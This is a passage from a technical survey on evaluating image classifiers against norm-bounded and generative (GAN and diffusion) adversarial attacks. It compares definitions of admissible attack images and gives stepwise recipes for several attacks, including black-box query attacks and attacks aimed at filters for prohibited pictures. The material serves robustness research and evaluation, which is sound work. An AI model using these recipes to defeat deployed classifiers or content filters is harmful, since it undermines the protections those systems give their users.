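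The inequality needs the small set to lie entirely inside the larger one, which can fail in two ways:

- **The small set may contain images whose correct label has changed.** Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, all with an l-infinity size of 240/255. Three of the results still showed a rose hip and the fourth did not. A model that changes its answer on the fourth is correct. This shouldn't happen at 8/255, but it limits how far an evaluator can enlarge the ball.
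- **The larger set may leave out part of the small one.** Images from a GAN do not generally include every noisy copy of every photograph, and Xiao and colleagues' models trained on latent attacks alone had almost no protection against pixel attacks. So a score from a generative attack can't replace a norm-bounded score either.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that a good score on the small set can mean little. They attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its l-infinity limit, by changing only background pixels and leaving a margin around each digit. The digits remained readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and half the time they needed six tries or fewer to cause an error.

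Neither attack used a generative model. If an attack that takes little compute has already refuted a general claim, a generative attack isn't needed. But if such attacks have failed to refute the claim, it still has to be tested with generative attacks, which are known to work on norm-robust models.

### Claims the defence never made

The most common objection is that the defence was only claimed to resist small changes. Song and colleagues' reviewers raised it, and it is correct when the claim is a certificate.

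A robustness claim is less convincing when a paper promises more in its introduction than it proves in its theorem. Gilmer and colleagues quote papers that call small perturbations a major security concern for real applications, and ask their authors either to study a realistic attacker or to give a reason other than security for the work. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) similarly complain that much of the literature treats l-infinity scores as comprehensive.

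These observations concern how researchers write, and neither paper measured how readers interpret the scores. If misreading were the only problem, printing the norm and limit beside every score would fix it with less work than a diffusion attack. The stronger reason to test is that some people rely on the broad reading. For example, a company that installs a certified classifier to block prohibited pictures is relying on robustness that the certificate doesn't cover, and which needs its own test.

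### Can an attacker without limits rank defences?

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make the best case for constraining attacks in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They write about language models but draw on the history of image classifiers. They argue that constraints reflect practical limits on attackers and make an evaluation meaningful, because an unconstrained attacker can typically get past any defence. They therefore consider unconstrained attacks more useful as a sanity check. If a defence seems to survive one, the evaluation is probably faulty.

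The sanity check works because an attacker with an unlimited pixel budget can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The model classifies the new image as a dog, and this counts as an error because the label is still "cat". The same reasoning does not apply to unrestricted adversarial examples. These must be images that the model gets wrong by human judgement, so no such attack would succeed against a perfect classifier.

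No classifier is perfect, however, which leads to a real difficulty. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary test images until the model gets one wrong. If the model's error rate is e, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

With 500 tries, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once is 99.3% against a model with a 1% error rate and practically 100% against one with a 5% error rate. Both models would therefore fail a test that measures only whether the attacker ever succeeds, even though one makes five times as many mistakes.

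Counting successes per attempt distinguishes the models, as does running every model on the same fixed images, which Song and colleagues did in their transfer experiment. Schwinn and colleagues' argument therefore rules out asking whether an unlimited attacker can ever succeed, but not using generative attacks with a fixed budget.

Researchers have not agreed on a limit for generative attacks, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. But norm limits are conventions too, and changing them also changes how models rank. Norms are also a poor guide to what people see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change in most norms. An evaluator can still rank models fairly by giving each attack the same generator, limit and budget, as long as the ranking states them. The main advantage of a small norm ball is that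 perturbed images keep their original labels, so nobody has to label them again.

### Norm robustness as an unsolved minimum

Some researchers would rather finish the easier problem first. Muthukumar and colleagues note that progress on RobustBench has plateaued well short of 100%. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote Gilmer and colleagues' paper, added a footnote to it defending work on small perturbations as basic research that may later help security. According to the paper, Goodfellow and two co-authors had proposed norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that a solution would generalise. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the best solutions so far amount to training on the metric and don't seem to generalise.

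Kang and colleagues' results suggest that both sides are partly right. They trained classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes against l-infinity attacks of various sizes, then tested them against six other kinds of attack, including simulated fog, snow and warping. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as one trained against the attack being tested.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against l-infinity attacks | Mean score against six other attacks |
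|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Norm training with moderate perturbations helped a lot against the other attacks. Training against larger perturbations raised the l-infinity score further but lowered the mean score on the other attacks, perhaps partly because the models also got worse at classifying unaltered images. None of the six attacks used a generative model. Xiao, Lin and their colleagues found that norm training helps only a little against latent attacks.

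So norm robustness is worth measuring alone when the aim is to study small perturbations. It's a poor basis for deciding what to deploy, because defences cost accuracy on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow's suggestion is to weigh that cost against how often attackers will actually appear. If a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs by c points and raises accuracy under attack by a points, it makes fewer mistakes overall only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

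$$p = \frac{c}{c + a}$$

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defence reduced total errors only if more than 7.1% of inputs were attacked. Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures show how much this threshold depends on the attack. Training on pixel attacks lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11.08 points and raised it by 44.79 points against pixel attacks, so it reduces total errors if at least 20% of inputs are attacked that way. It raised accuracy by only 5.10 points against latent attacks, which puts the threshold at 68%. A buyer relying on a norm-bounded score could therefore install a defence that they would reject after a generative test. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which a real buyer wouldn't.

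### Accidents

A safety-critical system can fail without an attacker. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, argue that a model that never makes confident mistakes would be protected against accidents as well as attacks. They also point out that resisting small pixel changes doesn't protect a model against small rotations, which cameras routinely produce.

An attack's success rate doesn't measure how often accidents will happen, because the attack searches for the worst case. Kang and colleagues found that random fog and snow barely affected classifiers, while fog and snow optimised against the model caused confident errors. A generative attack can help engineers find conditions they hadn't thought of, such as unusual lighting on a pedestrian, but they still need ordinary field data to learn how often those conditions occur. Some failures also have remedies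 outside the classifier. For example, stop signs sometimes blow over, so a self-driving car has to cope when one is missing.

### Which claims need a generative test

If a defence makes several claims, each needs its own row. For example, a paper that proves a certificate and also calls its model "secure" makes the first two claims in the table.

| Claim | Generative attacks | Why | What to run first |
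|---|---|---|---|
| "No change within this norm and limit alters the prediction" | Beside the point | Images outside the stated set can't contradict the proof | A check of the proof, and norm-bounded attacks to find errors in it |
| "This model is robust", with no stated limit | Required, unless a cheaper attack has already refuted the claim | The claim covers generated images, and norm-bounded scores don't predict performance on them | Norm-bounded attacks, rotations, background changes |
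| "This filter stops people who are paid to get past it" | Useful, and required if attackers already use generators or could cheaply start | Real attackers make large visible changes, but the documented ones are mostly simple | Tricks copied from real attempts, against the whole system |
| "This system is safe in ordinary use" | Useful for finding failures, but not for estimating how often they occur | Accidents aren't confined to small noise, but nobody is searching for the worst case | Field data, random weather and camera changes, tests with the classifier's answer missing or wrong |

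## Defining which generated inputs count as fair attacks

In a generative test, the tester has to decide which generated images to accept as fair attacks. These images form the *admissible set*. The model loses points for right answers if the set includes images whose correct label has changed, and it looks more robust than it is if the set leaves out images that a real attacker would use.

### Any image whose label people agree on

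The broadest choice is Song and colleagues' set of all inputs where the model's label differs from the one people give. It needs no source image and no distance limit. In practice, people's label comes from a vote. Write P_H(y | x) for the share of people who give image x the label y. When an attacker claims to have made an image of class y, the tester accepts it if it belongs to

$$S_{\text{label}}(y) = \{x : P_H(y \mid x) \ge \tau\}$$

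The threshold τ matters because an attacker can aim for ambiguous images. Suppose half of all people read a digit as a 3 and half as a 5. With five independent voters, a simple majority accepts it as a 3 half the time. Requiring four votes lowers this to 19%, and requiring all five lowers it to 3%.

A strict threshold also excludes fair images that people find slightly hard to label. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces partly because crowd workers find CIFAR-10's classes more ambiguous. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so crowd workers would need to be able to tell the breeds apart.

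No attack can search the whole set of images that people can label. Song and colleagues could search only the images their GAN could produce, so a model that withstood their attack could still fail on other images in the set.

### Adding a source image and imperceptibility

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for human studies of attack images, define unrestricted adversarial examples more narrowly. They start from a source image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model f gets right. The attacker transforms x into x′ by some method that has no norm limit on pixels. Write o(x) for people's most common label for an image and r(x) for their average rating of how modified it looks. The result counts if it meets three conditions:

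$$o(x') = o(x)$$

$$f(x') \neq o(x')$$

$$|r(x') - r(x)| \le \Delta$$

In a fair attack, people still give the image the same label, the model misclassifies it, and the image looks hardly more modified than a source image. Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance for this last condition, Δ, to 0.2 rating points. They compare ratings with those of ordinary source images rather than an ideal of photorealism, because many ImageNet photographs are low-resolution or badly lit to begin with.

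The conditions on the source image prevent an attacker from claiming success by leaving a misclassified photograph unchanged or by pushing the model from one valid label to another.

Every image that meets this definition is also in Song and colleagues' set, but much of that set does not meet the definition. Fazlija and colleagues exclude images generated from scratch, which have no source, and images that people can see have been altered. The third condition excludes a lot in practice. In their human study, none of the six attacks tested produced imperceptible images.

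That strictness is appropriate for an attacker who has to get past a human guard, but not for a spammer, whose picture only has to deliver its message. Taken literally, the definition also doesn't require x′ to resemble its own source, so an attacker could meet all three conditions by "transforming" one dog photograph into another ordinary dog photograph that the model misclassifies. A tester can prevent this by fixing the permitted transformations in advance.

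### Label changes inside a norm ball

The usual norm limits keep an image close to a labelled photograph and assume that the label still applies, because asking people about every image is slow. This assumption fails more often than one might expect.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter an image's correct label while the model's answer stays the same. On MNIST digits with an l-infinity limit of 0.3, people changed their label for 21% of the images altered by a program and 26% of those altered by hand. At a limit of 0.4, the figures rose to 37% and 88%. When the limit was instead on the number of changed pixels (the l0 norm), altering about 25 of the 784 pixels changed people's label 55% of the time.

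A norm-bounded test scores all these images by the original label, so it marks a model correct for ignoring a change that people can see. One model with a certified accuracy of 87% agreed with people on only 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The certificate was valid, but the prediction it guaranteed was wrong for many of these images.

MNIST limits are unusually large, and the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 looks much safer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the CIFAR-10 limit in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the model that tops RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. AutoAttack fooled that model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled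 it correctly, or if one human did so with high confidence.

By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid ones, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the model, and many of these images clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The others showed nothing recognisable. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The figure of 727 is rough because only three colleagues rated the pictures, and they also made mistakes on the unaltered versions. But their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions, so the attack itself caused many of the mistakes. The problem probably grows as models improve, since Bartoldson et al. cite earlier work in which images made to fool robust networks were also more likely to fool people.

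A better distance would not fully solve this. A distance is *aligned* with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because it would let anyone classify an image by finding the nearest of one labelled example per class. Any distance that a tester can compute will therefore include some images whose label has changed or exclude some whose label has not.

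### A radius around a latent

With a generator g, the tester can limit movement in the latent instead of in the pixels. For a starting latent z⁰ and class y, the set is

$$S_{\text{latent}} = \{g(z, y) : |z_i - z_i^0| \le \eta \text{ for every } i\}$$

A definition based on what the generator can make includes changes of slant, pose or lighting that would be very large in any pixel norm. It excludes anything the generator can't make, such as a photograph with faint noise on it. It also depends on the generator keeping the image in its class, but workers confirmed fewer than half of the "ones" that Song and colleagues generated to attack one of their classifiers.

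Song and colleagues didn't enforce the radius strictly. Their loss penalises the average excess over all the latent numbers, so a single number can far exceed η while adding little to the loss. If one of 128 numbers exceeds η by 1.28, the loss before weighting rises by just 0.01.

The radius is also easy to manipulate. For a second generator g′(z) = g(10z), a radius of 0.1 covers the same images as a radius of 1 does for g. A defender could advertise robustness at "radius 1" and choose a generator for which that radius covers almost nothing. An attacker can draw new starting latents until one works. Anyone who sets a latent limit therefore has to name the generator and fix the number of starts.

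Fazlija and colleagues still count attacks with a latent budget as unrestricted, because the changes to the pixels have no limit.

### A limit on perceptual distance

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a distance between images computed from a neural network's features. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used it to define an admissible set, against which they also trained models. The calculation goes as follows:

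1. Pass both images through an image classifier and record the output of each layer, which is a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each position.
2. Scale each list to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by √(w_l h_l), where w_l and h_l are the width and height of layer l's grid, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long vector φ(x) and take the straight-line distance between the two vectors.

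$$S_{\text{LPIPS}}(x) = \{x' : \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

(The original LPIPS also weights the features using human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out.)

If the layer outputs are never negative, the distance can't exceed √(2L) for L layers, or about 3.2 for five layers. This bound gives a sense of scale, but finding out which values of ε are noticeable requires testing people. Laidlaw and colleagues showed workers an ImageNet photograph and an attacked version for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. Workers called identical pairs "different" 4.1% of the time. The table shows how often they called attacked pairs "different". The last two rows use the same LPIPS limit but different search methods.

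| Attack | Medium limit | Called "different" | Large limit | Called "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity noise | 4/255 | 11% | 8/255 | 39% |
| Spatial warping | 0.05 | 17% | 0.1 | 37% |
| Recolouring | 0.06 | 42% | 0.12 | 75% |
| LPIPS, projected gradient search | 0.5 | 9% | 1 | 25% |
| LPIPS, penalty-based search | 0.5 | 27% | 1 | 45% |

At the same limit of 0.5, the second LPIPS attack fooled the model 98.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the first, but people noticed it three times as often. This suggests that a stronger search finds changes that are more noticeable than their LPIPS distance implies. Muthukumar and colleagues note that all such neural distances are themselves open to adversarial attack. Across attacks, average LPIPS distance correlated closely with noticeability (0.94), but a tester has to judge individual images.

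Thresholds don't transfer between networks, either. The 0.5 in the table was computed with AlexNet, whose distances tend to be about twice those of ResNet-50. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), a study of diffusion purification, replaced the norm with an LPIPS limit of 0.05 computed with a third network, VGG. This limit is not necessarily ten times stricter than 0.5, because the two are measured with different networks.

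Kassis and colleagues reused a limit from earlier work because a loose, uncalibrated one would count visibly altered images as successful attacks and make the defence look weaker than it is. They say a limit of 0.05 guarantees that people won't notice the change. That seems too strong, because two attacks at the same limit differed considerably in how noticeable they were in Laidlaw and colleagues' study.

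The tester should also avoid measuring distance with the model under test. Otherwise, a model could look robust only because it assigns large distances to the changes that fool it, which excludes them from the set of allowed attacks.

A limit on perceptual distance would exclude many fair attacks, even if the distance were measured perfectly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a sticker-like patch can be obvious without changing what the picture shows. Redrawing a dog in a new pose is also an obvious change, but the picture still shows a dog. An image generated from scratch has no original from which to measure distance.

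### Named transformations

Another option is to list the permitted changes and give each a strength setting s:

$$S_{\text{named}}(x) = \{T_s(x) : T \text{ is on the list},\ 0 \le s \le s_{\max}\}$$

Muthukumar and colleagues used 30 types of corruption, including blur, fog, JPEG compression and cut-out squares, at five severity levels each. This test is easy to reproduce, and a buyer can see exactly what it covered.

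The same level can have very different effects depending on the transformation. Muthukumar and colleagues found weather effects harder than random noise at every level, and the strongest weather and digital effects tend to remove most of the useful content, so some images may no longer have a clear label. In the table above, workers noticed the medium recolouring more than twice as often as the medium warping. The list also leaves out any transformation its author didn't think of, and a defender can train on the ones it includes. Muthukumar and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on common corruptions can overfit to particular types.

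Limiting an edit to one intended change is harder with an image generator than with a filter. A fog filter adds only fog, but a generator prompted to add fog may also change the object.

### Measuring movement towards other classes

Muthukumar and colleagues tried to replace the norm with a measure that takes the classification task into account. A *threat function* gives each change δ to an image x a score for how close it comes to changing the correct label. Theirs, called Projected Displacement, treats a change as dangerous if it moves the image towards a picture of something else. For each stored training image x̃ of another class, they take the direction from x to x̃:

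$$u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}$$

$$d(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle,\ 0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}$$

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves along u, and β is 1/2. The score reaches 1 when the change goes halfway to some stored image of another class, and the admissible set contains all changes that score 1 or less. With 50 stored images for each of the 999 other ImageNet classes, every photograph has 49,950 directions u.

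The set includes noise and blur because they can move an image a long way without moving it towards any particular other image. In an idealised version that uses the true class boundaries, a perfect classifier would always score 100%, which isn't guaranteed with a large norm ball. The set is also convex, so a program like AutoAttack can project onto it as it does with a norm ball.

On ImageNet, a cut-off of 1 separated most of the common corruptions from changes that alter the label. But this was a fairly easy test, because each label-changing example was the full difference between two photographs of different classes. The test didn't include small, deliberate edits like those of Tramèr and colleagues.

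Muthukumar and colleagues also rescored six RobustBench models at an l-infinity limit of 16/255, keeping only changes that scored within the limit on the new measure too. The top model's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and the last-placed model's rose from 4% to 17%, which moved it up one place. They take the rise as a sign that the measure removes unfair changes, but removing any of the attacker's options, fair or unfair, can't lower accuracy. They also projected the standard attack's output onto the new set, and they acknowledge that an attack designed for that set would often find more mistakes.

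The measure's main weakness for generated images is that it still compares pixels, so a dog redrawn on grass may move towards stored pictures of sheep on grass. One variant addresses this by counting only the pixels of the main object. In one example, it lowered the score of a background change from 1.4 to 0 and raised the score of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. Another variant gives higher scores to movement towards similar classes, so that a model is penalised less for confusing two breeds of hound than for confusing a hound with a fire engine.

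### Limits on queries and computing

The last kind of limit applies to the search and can be combined with any of the sets above:

$$S_N(x) = \{x' \in S(x) : \text{the attack finds } x' \text{ within } N \text{ queries}\}$$

The set of generated inputs that count as fair attacks depends on the attack program, so it grows when somebody writes a better one. The number of tries an attacker gets should match what the real system allows. Kassis and colleagues describe earlier work that allowed ten tries, reasoning that a login system would then block the attacker. They object that a spammer or phisher can often keep trying. The limit matters a lot for a defence that behaves randomly, because an image that fails on one try may succeed on the next.

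An attacker can get round a query limit by preparing images on another model. Song and colleagues' transferred images sometimes fooled a second classifier that was never queried during the search. Limits on computing time favour slow defences, because an attacker gets about a hundredth as many steps against a defence that takes a hundred times longer to run. Counting model calls avoids both problems, as long as calls to substitute models count too.

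### One digit, two attacks

Suppose an MNIST image shows a 3 and, for simplicity, every pixel is either black or white. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Suppose the model still classifies the edited image as a 3. Then suppose a GAN redraws the original 3 with thicker, more slanted strokes, which changes 80 pixels. Everyone still reads it as a 3, but the model classifies it as an 8.

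The edit has an l2 size of √20 ≈ 4.5, and the redrawn digit has an l2 size of √80 ≈ 8.9. Any l0 or l2 limit that allows the redrawn 3 therefore also allows the edit that changed the label.

Projected Displacement can also fail here. With black and white pixels, its score is 2k/n, where n is the number of pixels in which a stored image differs from the original and k is how many of those the attack changes. For the edit, k is at most 20, so if every stored image of another digit differs from the original in at least 40 pixels, the edit scores 1 or less and counts as safe. But if a stored 8 differs from the original in 100 pixels and the GAN changes 60 of them, the redrawn 3 scores 1.2 and is excluded from the set, even though it is clearly readable.

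| Definition | 20-pixel edit (people see 5, model says 3) | Redrawn digit (people see 3, model says 8) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 25 changed pixels | Admitted, and "3" scores as correct | Excluded |
| Song and colleagues | The model is wrong | The model is wrong |
| Fazlija and colleagues | Excluded, because people's label changed | Counts if it looks no more modified than real digits |
| Latent radius around a generated 3 | Excluded, unless the GAN can make it from a nearby latent | Counts if the latent stays within η |
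| LPIPS limit | Depends on the network and limit | Depends on the network and limit |
| Named changes: slant and thickness | Excluded | Counts if within the strength limits |
| Projected Displacement of at most 1 | Admitted if no stored image of another digit is very close | May be excluded |

A tester is sure to detect that the edited image is no longer a 3 only under the two definitions that rely on human judgement. A tester who uses any of the other limits should therefore have people check the labels, at least for the images that determine the score. These limits are still useful because they fix how much freedom the attacker has, so others can run the same test on another model.

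## Constructing attacks with diffusion models and other generators

Song and colleagues' GAN search changed a latent and rendered each image in a single pass. Diffusion models let an attacker intervene in more places, and newer attacks have used the noisy latent, each denoising step, the compressed code behind the image, and the caption. People are too slow to label images while an attack is running, so each attack uses a substitute that doesn't guarantee the label stays correct, such as a fixed layout, a prompt that names the class, or an object detector.

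### Inverting a photograph and optimising its latent

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which redraws a photograph with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. An unrelated method with the same name computes gradients through the purifier to attack classifiers that use diffusion purification. Scores for the two methods are not comparable, so anyone who reports a "DiffAttack" result should say which one they ran.

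Chen, Chen and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Run DDIM inversion on the photograph for 5 of the sampler's 20 steps. The resulting latent is only partly noisy and still contains the layout.
2. Tune one of the model's text embeddings until denoising this latent reproduces the photograph closely.
3. Denoise the latent with the class name as the prompt, and give the image to a *surrogate*, a classifier whose weights the attacker has.
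4. Change the latent to reduce the loss below, then repeat from step 3 for 30 rounds.
5. Submit the final image to the real target, which has played no part until now.

$$\text{loss} = \alpha L_{\text{attack}} + \beta L_{\text{transfer}} + \gamma L_{\text{structure}}$$

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -J(x', y) \qquad L_{\text{transfer}} = \mathrm{Var}(C) \qquad L_{\text{structure}} = \|S - S_0\|_2^2$$

J is the surrogate's cross-entropy on the new image x′ for the correct label y, so the first term falls as the surrogate does worse. C is the cross-attention map, which shows how strongly the diffusion model links each part of the picture to the class name. Spreading that attention evenly makes the object harder for the diffusion model to find, in the hope that other classifiers will miss it too. S is the self-attention map, which shows how parts of the picture relate to one another, and S₀ is the same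 map for the unchanged latent. Keeping S close to S₀ preserves the layout.

Only the third term protects the label, and it does so indirectly. The number of inverted steps seems to matter more. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs (lower is closer). Unaltered test images scored 57.8. Inverting ten steps gave 97.9, and inverting five gave 66.7. The self-attention term and the tuned embedding together lowered the five-step score only to 62.3.

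With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack cut that model's accuracy to 3.7%. Ten other models averaged 39.2% accuracy under the attack, compared with about 89% on unaltered images. The attack therefore works much better on a model whose gradients it uses.

*Content-Based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen et al., 2023) presents Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), which is built on Stable Diffusion and also starts by mapping a photograph to a latent. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, it then runs PGD on that latent. ACA relies on the generator to keep its images realistic, on the assumption that a model trained on natural images can produce only natural-looking ones.

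Realistic adversarial images can still differ in content from the originals. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks and showed that ACA added a second aircraft to one picture and redrew the scenery around a van in another. The label "aircraft" is still correct with a second aircraft in the picture, but the answer to "how many aircraft are there?" would change. ACA's images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.386 from the originals, compared with 0.143 for DiffAttack. *SCA* (2024) uses a method similar to ACA's but adds semantic guidance to the search to keep the content more consistent.

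### Steering the sampler with the classifier's gradient

Instead of changing a latent and denoising it afterwards, an attacker can push the image towards a mistake during every denoising step. The idea is to sample from a distribution that combines two preferences:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto e^{-c\,L(x,\,y_{\text{target}})} \cdot p_{\text{diffusion}}(x)$$

The first factor favours images that the classifier assigns to the wrong class, and the second favours images that the diffusion model is likely to produce. Chen, Cheng and colleagues set out how this becomes a small change to ordinary sampling. If a normal denoising step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the attack draws it from

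$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_t + \frac{c}{T}\,\Sigma_t\, g_t,\ \Sigma_t\right), \qquad g_t = -\nabla L(\hat{x}_0, y_{\text{target}})$$

Here T is the number of steps, c sets the strength of the attack, and x̂₀ is the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image. The attack computes the gradient on this estimate because the unfinished image is still noisy, and classifiers handle noisy images badly.

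*AdvDiff* (2023) applies this idea to any pre-trained diffusion model that accepts a class or prompt. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, it adds one push during denoising and another to the choice of starting noise. The image can start from pure noise, so its label depends on the class the attacker requested, as in Song and colleagues' GAN search.

AdvDiffuser has a more direct safeguard, a map of the regions that matter most for the class. It perturbs the estimated clean image at each step but leaves those regions largely unchanged. ScoreAG, from *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), belongs to the same family of attacks.

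These attacks need the gradients of the target or a surrogate. *NatADiff* (2025) notes that the gradient of a non-robust classifier gives the sampler only limited guidance. Its method therefore also uses what the diffusion model has learned about the classes, with a prompt that names both the true class and a chosen wrong one. The prompt is meant to produce pictures near the boundary between the two classes, like the photographs that classifiers naturally get wrong. It also makes the label less certain, because people may see the wrong class too.

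### Optimising an autoencoder's latent

Latent diffusion models work on compressed codes, and an attacker can use the part that compresses images without doing any denoising. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, did this with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Their attack encodes a photograph x as a latent and adjusts the latent z for 150 steps to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\ell\left(f(t(D(z))),\, y\right)\right] + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(|D(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon,\ 0\right)$$

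D is the decoder, f the surrogate, ℓ its cross-entropy loss and n the number of pixel values. The first term averages the loss over random resizes and crops t, four per step, so that the attack still works after the target's preprocessing. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The second term penalises pixel changes larger than ε, which Shaar and colleagues set to 16/255. Every ten steps, the attack blurs its change to the latent, which removes small artefacts.

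The value of ε looks like an l-infinity limit, but the attack does not enforce it. An image that stays within 16/255 of the original must have a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of pixel error on which higher means closer) of at least

$$20\log_{10}\frac{255}{16} \approx 24.05 \text{ dB}$$

The attack images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 22.26 dB, so a typical one lies outside the 16/255 ball. Changing ε from 4/255 to 32/255 hardly affected the success rate, which stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. These results therefore shouldn't appear beside scores from norm-bounded attacks at 16/255. Encoding and decoding a photograph with no attack gave a PSNR of 25.98 dB, a root-mean-square change of about 13 pixel levels, which is already outside the standard 8/255 ball.

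The method's attacks transfer well between models, but the images are visibly damaged. Images made using ResNet-50 fooled nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 51.1% for DiffAttack in the same test. Eight people judged only 19% of the images to be originals, compared with 57% for DiffAttack and 91.5% for real photographs. They weren't asked what the pictures showed, so the test doesn't show whether the images still match their labels.

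### Querying a black-box model

An attacker who can't compute gradients can send the target many slightly different images and learn from its answers. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, did this with StyleGAN2, using only the target's top label. To make a picture of person A that the target identifies as person B, the attack works as follows:

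1. Encode a photograph of each person as a GAN latent.
2. Start from B's latent, which the target already labels as B.
3. Move the latent towards A's while checking that the label stays B.
4. Stop when the queries run out, and keep the closest image found.

The label is B from the start, so the attack's success rate is 100% by construction. The useful measure is how much the final image looks like A. Na and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 queries per image, which would cost up to $20 at the $0.001 per query they give for one commercial service.

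A search inside a GAN can also reach only the images that the GAN can make. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gets round this by taking the difference between two generated images and adding it to the original photograph:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_0 + \left(G(z_1) - G(z_2)\right)$$

If each latent has k numbers, the search has up to 2k dimensions instead of k. The search also starts without reconstruction errors, because setting z₁ = z₂ leaves the photograph unchanged.

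Chen, Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the target's probabilities, and they put the queries inside the diffusion process. The photograph goes through five steps of DDIM inversion, as in DiffAttack. The attack then updates the latent once before denoising and once after each of the five denoising steps. In the strongest version, each update tries random directions u and estimates the gradient from the results:

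$$\hat{g} = \sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x)}{q\,\eta}\, u_k$$

S is the logarithm of the target's probability for the most likely wrong class, and η is a small step. If moving along u raises S, the estimate gains a component in that direction. The update then moves the latent in the direction given by the sign of ĝ. Each of the six updates can use 60 queries, for a total of 360 per image, and can change any number in the latent by up to 0.1. That limit applies to each update separately, so the total change can be larger.

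Across eleven ordinary classifiers, the attack lowered average accuracy from 89.4% to 21.3% with 360 queries and to 12.1% with 720. Adding optional guidance, which steers each denoising step towards the class that the target classifier currently ranks second, lowered the 720-query figure to 6.1%. Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that strong guidance can add features of the competing class. In a toy example with three clusters of points, ordinary denoising pulled samples back to their original class, and the attack succeeded in only 10% of runs. With guidance, it succeeded in all of them. The pull towards the original class also helps keep the original label correct, so labels need careful checking when an attack overcomes it.

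The same study also found that scoring attack images before saving them can overstate the attack's success. An adapted version of Na and colleagues' attack leaves its images right on the classifier's decision boundary, and many returned to their original class when saved as 8-bit files. Evaluators should save and reload every attack image before scoring it.

### Searching over captions

All the attacks so far need some numerical signal inside the generator. A caption search needs only a text-to-image model that works. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) start from a labelled photograph but use only its label:

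1. Write a plain caption, such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. Ask a language model (GPT-6 Luna) for ten edits that add something to the scene, change the object's appearance or change the setting. Each must keep the word "dragonfly".
3. Discard captions with a perplexity of 80 or more, which means that a second language model finds the wording unlikely.
4. Generate one picture from each remaining caption.
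5. Discard pictures in which an object detector can't find a dragonfly.
6. Give the rest to a surrogate, keep the caption whose picture causes the highest loss, and repeat from step 2 with that caption.

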